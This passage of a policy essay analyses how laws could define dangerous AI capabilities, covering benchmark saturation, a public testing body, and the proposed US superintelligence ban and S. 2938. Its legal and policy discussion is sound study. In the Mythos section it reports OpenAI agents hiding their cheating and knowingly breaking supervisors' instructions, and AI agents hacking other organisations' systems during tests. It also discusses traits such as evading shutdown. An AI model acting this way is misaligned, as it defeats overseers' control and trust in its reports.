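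A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so a stronger model cannot score noticeably higher. In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted by Axios. This made the company less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports. In February it had said that ruling out that a model had reached its research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A law covering models that score 90 percent on a saturated test would soon cover every serious new model and would not help the regulator rank them.

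An index of many tests stays useful longer than a single test because its maker can add harder ones. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026, Epoch found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. At 14 points a year, the best score would reach 188 a year later and 216 after three years. If a legislature had set its threshold at 174, a developer one year behind the leader would cross it in late 2027, and one three years behind would cross it in late 2029.

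The growing number of covered models would be a fault if the law meant to cover only the frontier, but appropriate if a score of 174 marked a real danger and society's defences had not improved. In that case the fixed score would have an advantage over a fixed compute threshold, because it would still cover a model that reached 174 with a tenth of the compute. But an index of general ability could miss a specialised biology model. A model's score can also change when Epoch adds tests or revises its estimates of their difficulty, so a statute would have to specify an edition of the index.

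Under Anthropic's higher weapons threshold, testers compare what a team could do with the model to what it could have done with the best models of 2023. If they compared each model only with its predecessor, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any one of them seeming important. The fixed baseline prevents this, but it will become harder to reconstruct as fewer people remember how to work without newer models.

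The wording of a threshold can also go out of date. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, then revised the research threshold in April and again in July. Under the July revision, AI must be accelerating progress, not just preventing a slowdown, to meet the threshold. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It declared the threshold met four months after the July revision. A legislature would have struggled to keep up with these changes.

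### A definition that a public body keeps current

A legislature could describe the dangerous abilities in general terms and have a public body turn them into tests. The body would choose the tests and passing scores, and replace both as they became outdated. Anthropic supports something close to this. Its policy suggests that third parties should probably determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The list of them in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which a proposed US law would ban.

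The main argument for a public body is that developers should not write the thresholds that bind them. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as serious, while OpenAI's 2025 framework uses a fivefold increase, and either company can revise its figure. A common definition would also let the body compare evidence across companies. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A body with internal data from every leading developer would be much more likely to find out which explanation is right.

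Such a body could keep the questions secret so that developers couldn't train on them. But a company is entitled to know what the law requires, and a secret test with a secret pass mark could be challenged as vague. As a compromise, the body could follow the model of professional examinations and publish the standard, the format and sample questions, but not the questions it will use. A model could still recognise the format.

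Another objection is that developers could not know before training whether the law would apply. Compute could again serve as a first filter, provided the body could also require tests of smaller models it had reason to suspect. The body's definition could combine a fixed standard for known dangers with a moving one for new models, whereas the EU's test compares models only with the current leaders.

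METR's assessment of one company against one threshold took about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it twice a year at ten companies would take about 550 person-weeks, or about 12 people working full time, not counting any work on biology or cyberattacks. Governments would have to compete for those people with the companies they were assessing. The assessing body would also hold forecasts and dangerous test results in one place, which would make it a target for spies.

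Updating the tests quickly enough is harder. If the body had to go through ordinary US rulemaking for each new test, a test could saturate before the rule took effect. The legislature could authorise faster updates in advance, but that would give officials more power over which companies face expensive duties, and a government that wanted to help its domestic industry could pressure them to raise the threshold. Requiring the body to publish its reasons, and letting companies appeal while the duties stay in force, would limit this but slow updates somewhat.

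The legislature would still have to decide who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive. If developers must show that they are below a threshold, the definition will cover some harmless models, as Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4 may have done. If the public body must show that a developer is above it, the company whose research had sped up by between 1.5 and 2.8 times would not be covered until it chose to declare that it had crossed the threshold.

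## The proposed US ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) would define the AI it covers by capability. In a criminal trial, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant's conduct involved AI that met this definition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill on September 23, 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* (2026). *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases, and that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

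The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and any system with one of six "precursor" characteristics. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a system and get the department's approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

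### Matching or exceeding human ability

Cappelletti reports that the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had given a wider definition, covering a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks. If the introduced bill drops "match", a system that did most office work exactly as well as the staff would no longer qualify on that ground. The difference may only reflect the journalist's shorter paraphrase.

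Neither version specifies which humans to compare the system with. The OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was better at those problems than almost everyone alive, but only about as good as the best school-age competitors. A model can also outperform most adults at many tasks and fail at one that a child finds easy.

The phrase "can easily be modified", like a similar clause in President Biden's 2023 order, keeps a developer from avoiding coverage by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. It may also cover a model sold without the tools it needs. But how easy a modification is depends on who makes it. Anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can often remove its refusals with a little extra training, which a customer who can only send it questions cannot do. A company with 20,000 chips might even find it easy to train the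 model for another month.

### The six precursor characteristics

The ban on precursors covers much weaker systems. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, explains that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and internal use counts as deployment. Reason and Roll Call between them name five:

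- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- circumventing restrictions to hack into computers
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions.

The sixth may be resistance to being switched off. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 3 press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gave "subverting shutdown commands" as an example of the dangerous abilities the ban would cover.

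The phrase "could lead to" defines a system by what it might become or help someone build. A model that speeds up AI research may never be superintelligent itself but could help produce a successor that is. The phrase also sets no minimum probability, whereas the 2026 pathogen policy requires a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome.

It is also unclear how the phrase relates to the list. If the six characteristics are only examples, others that could lead to superintelligence also count, and long-term memory is an obvious candidate. If the list is complete, a listed characteristic might count automatically, or only when it could lead to superintelligence in that system. A poker program that bluffs deceives humans, but nobody expects it to lead to superintelligence. The ban would cover it only if a listed characteristic counts automatically.

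### Applying the list to Claude Mythos 5.2

To "automate" AI research could mean doing all of it or any part of it, and whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, qualifies depends on which is meant. If any part is enough, Mythos qualifies, but so do the simple programs that engineers have used for years to tune training settings. If the system must do all of it, Mythos probably doesn't qualify, because Anthropic did not consider it to have met the company's own research threshold, which includes replacing all of the company's research staff.

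The phrase "greatly accelerate" doesn't specify how much a system must speed up research, so it is unclear whether Mythos qualifies. The doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic might be enough, but Anthropic uses many models, and a prosecutor would have to show how much of the acceleration came from Mythos.

The ability to hack is easier to establish, because a tester can demonstrate it. Mythos very likely has it, since an earlier Claude model and OpenAI's agents both broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. But a security firm needs much the same ability to find weaknesses in a client's network, and a capability test cannot distinguish this use from a criminal one.

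Anthropic had already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as past its lower weapons threshold, but judged that Mythos fell short of the higher one. A model far below both thresholds could still provide "uplift", since the word requires only some improvement over what a person could do without the model. The word also needs a baseline, such as the 2023 models that Anthropic uses for its higher threshold.

According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents looking for answers to their assignment tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. But almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie for a novelist, so if the capacity for deception is enough, this characteristic covers nearly all chatbots. A court might limit it to systems that mislead their own operators.

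Mythos can write software, so it could probably rewrite the instructions and tools it works with if an operator gave it the necessary access. To change its own parameters, it would also need access to the file storing them and chips for retraining. Its ability to evade shutdown may also depend partly on what the operator lets it access. In a loose sense, even a spam filter that learns from users' corrections modifies its own functions.

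Mythos has at least four of the five known characteristics on a broad reading, and the ban applies to a system with any one of them. On a narrow reading, hacking is the characteristic Anthropic would find hardest to deny.

### The sponsors' statements about current models

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw models that leading companies are developing today. As evidence, it cites the sponsors' statement, made when they introduced the bill, that existing models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list. Earlier that month, Casar had described models "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" in the release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, and had called for an immediate ban on systems "too powerful to control".

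These statements suggest that the sponsors mean to cover some current systems. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. Banning only the strongest models would be compatible with that. The sponsors argue for acting now on the grounds that companies have already lost control of their systems. They point out that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done, and that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards.

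Under the early summary, a developer could also keep an existing model by removing its dangerous capabilities under the new department's supervision. The department would supervise the destruction only of superintelligence itself. This works only if the developer is allowed to possess the model during the removal. Removing a model's ability to exploit security flaws may also weaken its ability to find and repair them, because both rely on much of the same knowledge.

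If the sponsors do intend to ban today's leading models, Reason's objection counts more against the bill's title than its definition, because the title suggests a ban on something that does not exist yet. A legislator could support a ban on superintelligence without wanting to remove a widely used coding tool. Some supporters of regulation also hesitated. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

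### Casar's narrower ban

In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He told a podcast that the bill would be an important priority for the new Congress and might win Republican support. When asked how it would work, he pointed to S. 5493, which, according to Reason, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna was planning a similar law, the Human Control Over AI Act, which would add criminal penalties and ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

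A narrower ban would avoid the questions about deception and weapons, but it would keep the characteristic concerning AI research, which is among the hardest to define. Anthropic and other developers already use AI to build their next models, so the law would have to specify where ordinary assistance ends. The law could prohibit a procedure instead of a capability, such as letting an AI system design, train and approve its successor without a human decision. A developer would know in advance whether it was doing that, but it could evade the ban by having someone approve thousands of changes that nobody had time to understand. In 2016, Uber similarly argued that California's self-driving law did not cover its cars because a person was watching the road.

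### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), introduced in September 2025, also defines superintelligence, but does not use that definition to decide whom to punish. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, the bill covers "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Counting integer operations prevents developers from avoiding the threshold by training with integers instead of floating-point numbers. The Secretary of Energy could propose another definition of "advanced" by rule, but Congress would have to approve it.

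Developers of these systems would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, nobody could deploy such a system commercially without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation. The tests would include attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, using methods at least as strong as those real attackers use.

The bill's separate definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. The bill uses this definition mainly to specify what the testing programme should look for. According to Congress.wiki, the programme would help Congress assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human control, and would develop options for the government's response, including nationalisation. The Secretary would have to recommend a permanent framework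 to Congress within 360 days of enactment.

Under S. 2938, officials who misjudge whether a model is close to superintelligence may give Congress bad advice, but their mistake doesn't change the developer's duties. The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations makes those duties certain but excludes dangerous models that fall below it, which S. 5493 would cover. S. 2938 restricts deployment, while S. 5493 would also prohibit development, possession, funding and internal use.

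### Vagueness and prison terms

A cautious company can respond to a vague reporting duty by filing a report that may not be required. Under a vague ban, it would have to avoid building the model, and people who decide to build it anyway risk prison. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said it tolerates more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones because the consequences of imprecision are less severe.

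Vague criminal laws also give prosecutors too much choice over whom to charge. If every leading developer has a model with at least one listed characteristic, the government could charge a company that had criticised it and leave the others alone. Courts also tend to resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so a developer with a dangerous model might go free because the meaning of "greatly" was unclear.

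According to Reason, the criminal penalties in S. 5493 apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In US criminal law, people are usually reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and take it anyway. An engineer could therefore be convicted without wanting a model that hacks or being certain of getting one. Requiring a guilty state of mind can help a vague law survive in court because it protects people who had no idea they were doing anything wrong, but requiring only recklessness protects them less than requiring intent would.

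The words "could lead to" may be the hardest to defend. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a crime involved a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to estimate the risk from an imagined typical version of the crime instead of from what the defendant had done. A jury deciding whether a characteristic could lead to superintelligence would have to predict how a technology would develop, based on conflicting expert testimony. The Court did not generally object to laws that require judging the risk of real conduct, so a judge might save the ban by treating the six characteristics as a complete list and asking only whether the system displayed one.

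Sanders and Casar compare their 20-year maximum penalty with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But the Atomic Energy Act defines an atomic weapon partly by its "principal purpose", which must be use as a weapon or development of one. Someone building a bomb knows its purpose, whereas a company that trains a general-purpose model to write software may make it skilled at hacking as a by-product.

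### What a developer could know before training

Before training a model, a developer can calculate how much compute it will use but can only forecast whether it will hack or deceive. A leading company can make some of these forecasts easily. If its current model can break into computers, a larger successor almost certainly will be able to as well, and starting the training run could be reckless. A smaller company whose last model showed none of the characteristics has much less evidence. It might discover the ability only by testing the finished model, when it would already have developed the model and would possess it.

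A company's own tests could become evidence against it. Anthropic, for example, concluded that Claude Opus 4 might have reached a weapons threshold. Under S. 5493, a memo recording such a conclusion could help prosecutors show that staff knew of a risk. A company that tested less would leave less evidence, so the law would need to require testing or bar prosecutors from using honest test reports.

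Because possession would be banned, the definition would still matter long after training. Suppose a university downloads an open model that displays none of the six characteristics, and a year later someone publishes tools that let the model hack. It may then be illegal for the university to keep its copy, even though the copy has not changed. The university would probably not be reckless until it heard about the tools, and would then have to decide whether to delete the model.

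The new department's review of development plans could remove much of this uncertainty if its approval protected developers from prosecution. Drug law offers a model for updating the ban itself. Congress lets the Attorney General temporarily add a dangerous substance to the list of controlled drugs after giving public notice, and the Supreme Court upheld that power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). The department could similarly publish tests for each characteristic and reserve prison terms for people who kept developing or using a model after it failed a test. Developers would still often learn the result only after training, but they could stop before committing a crime.
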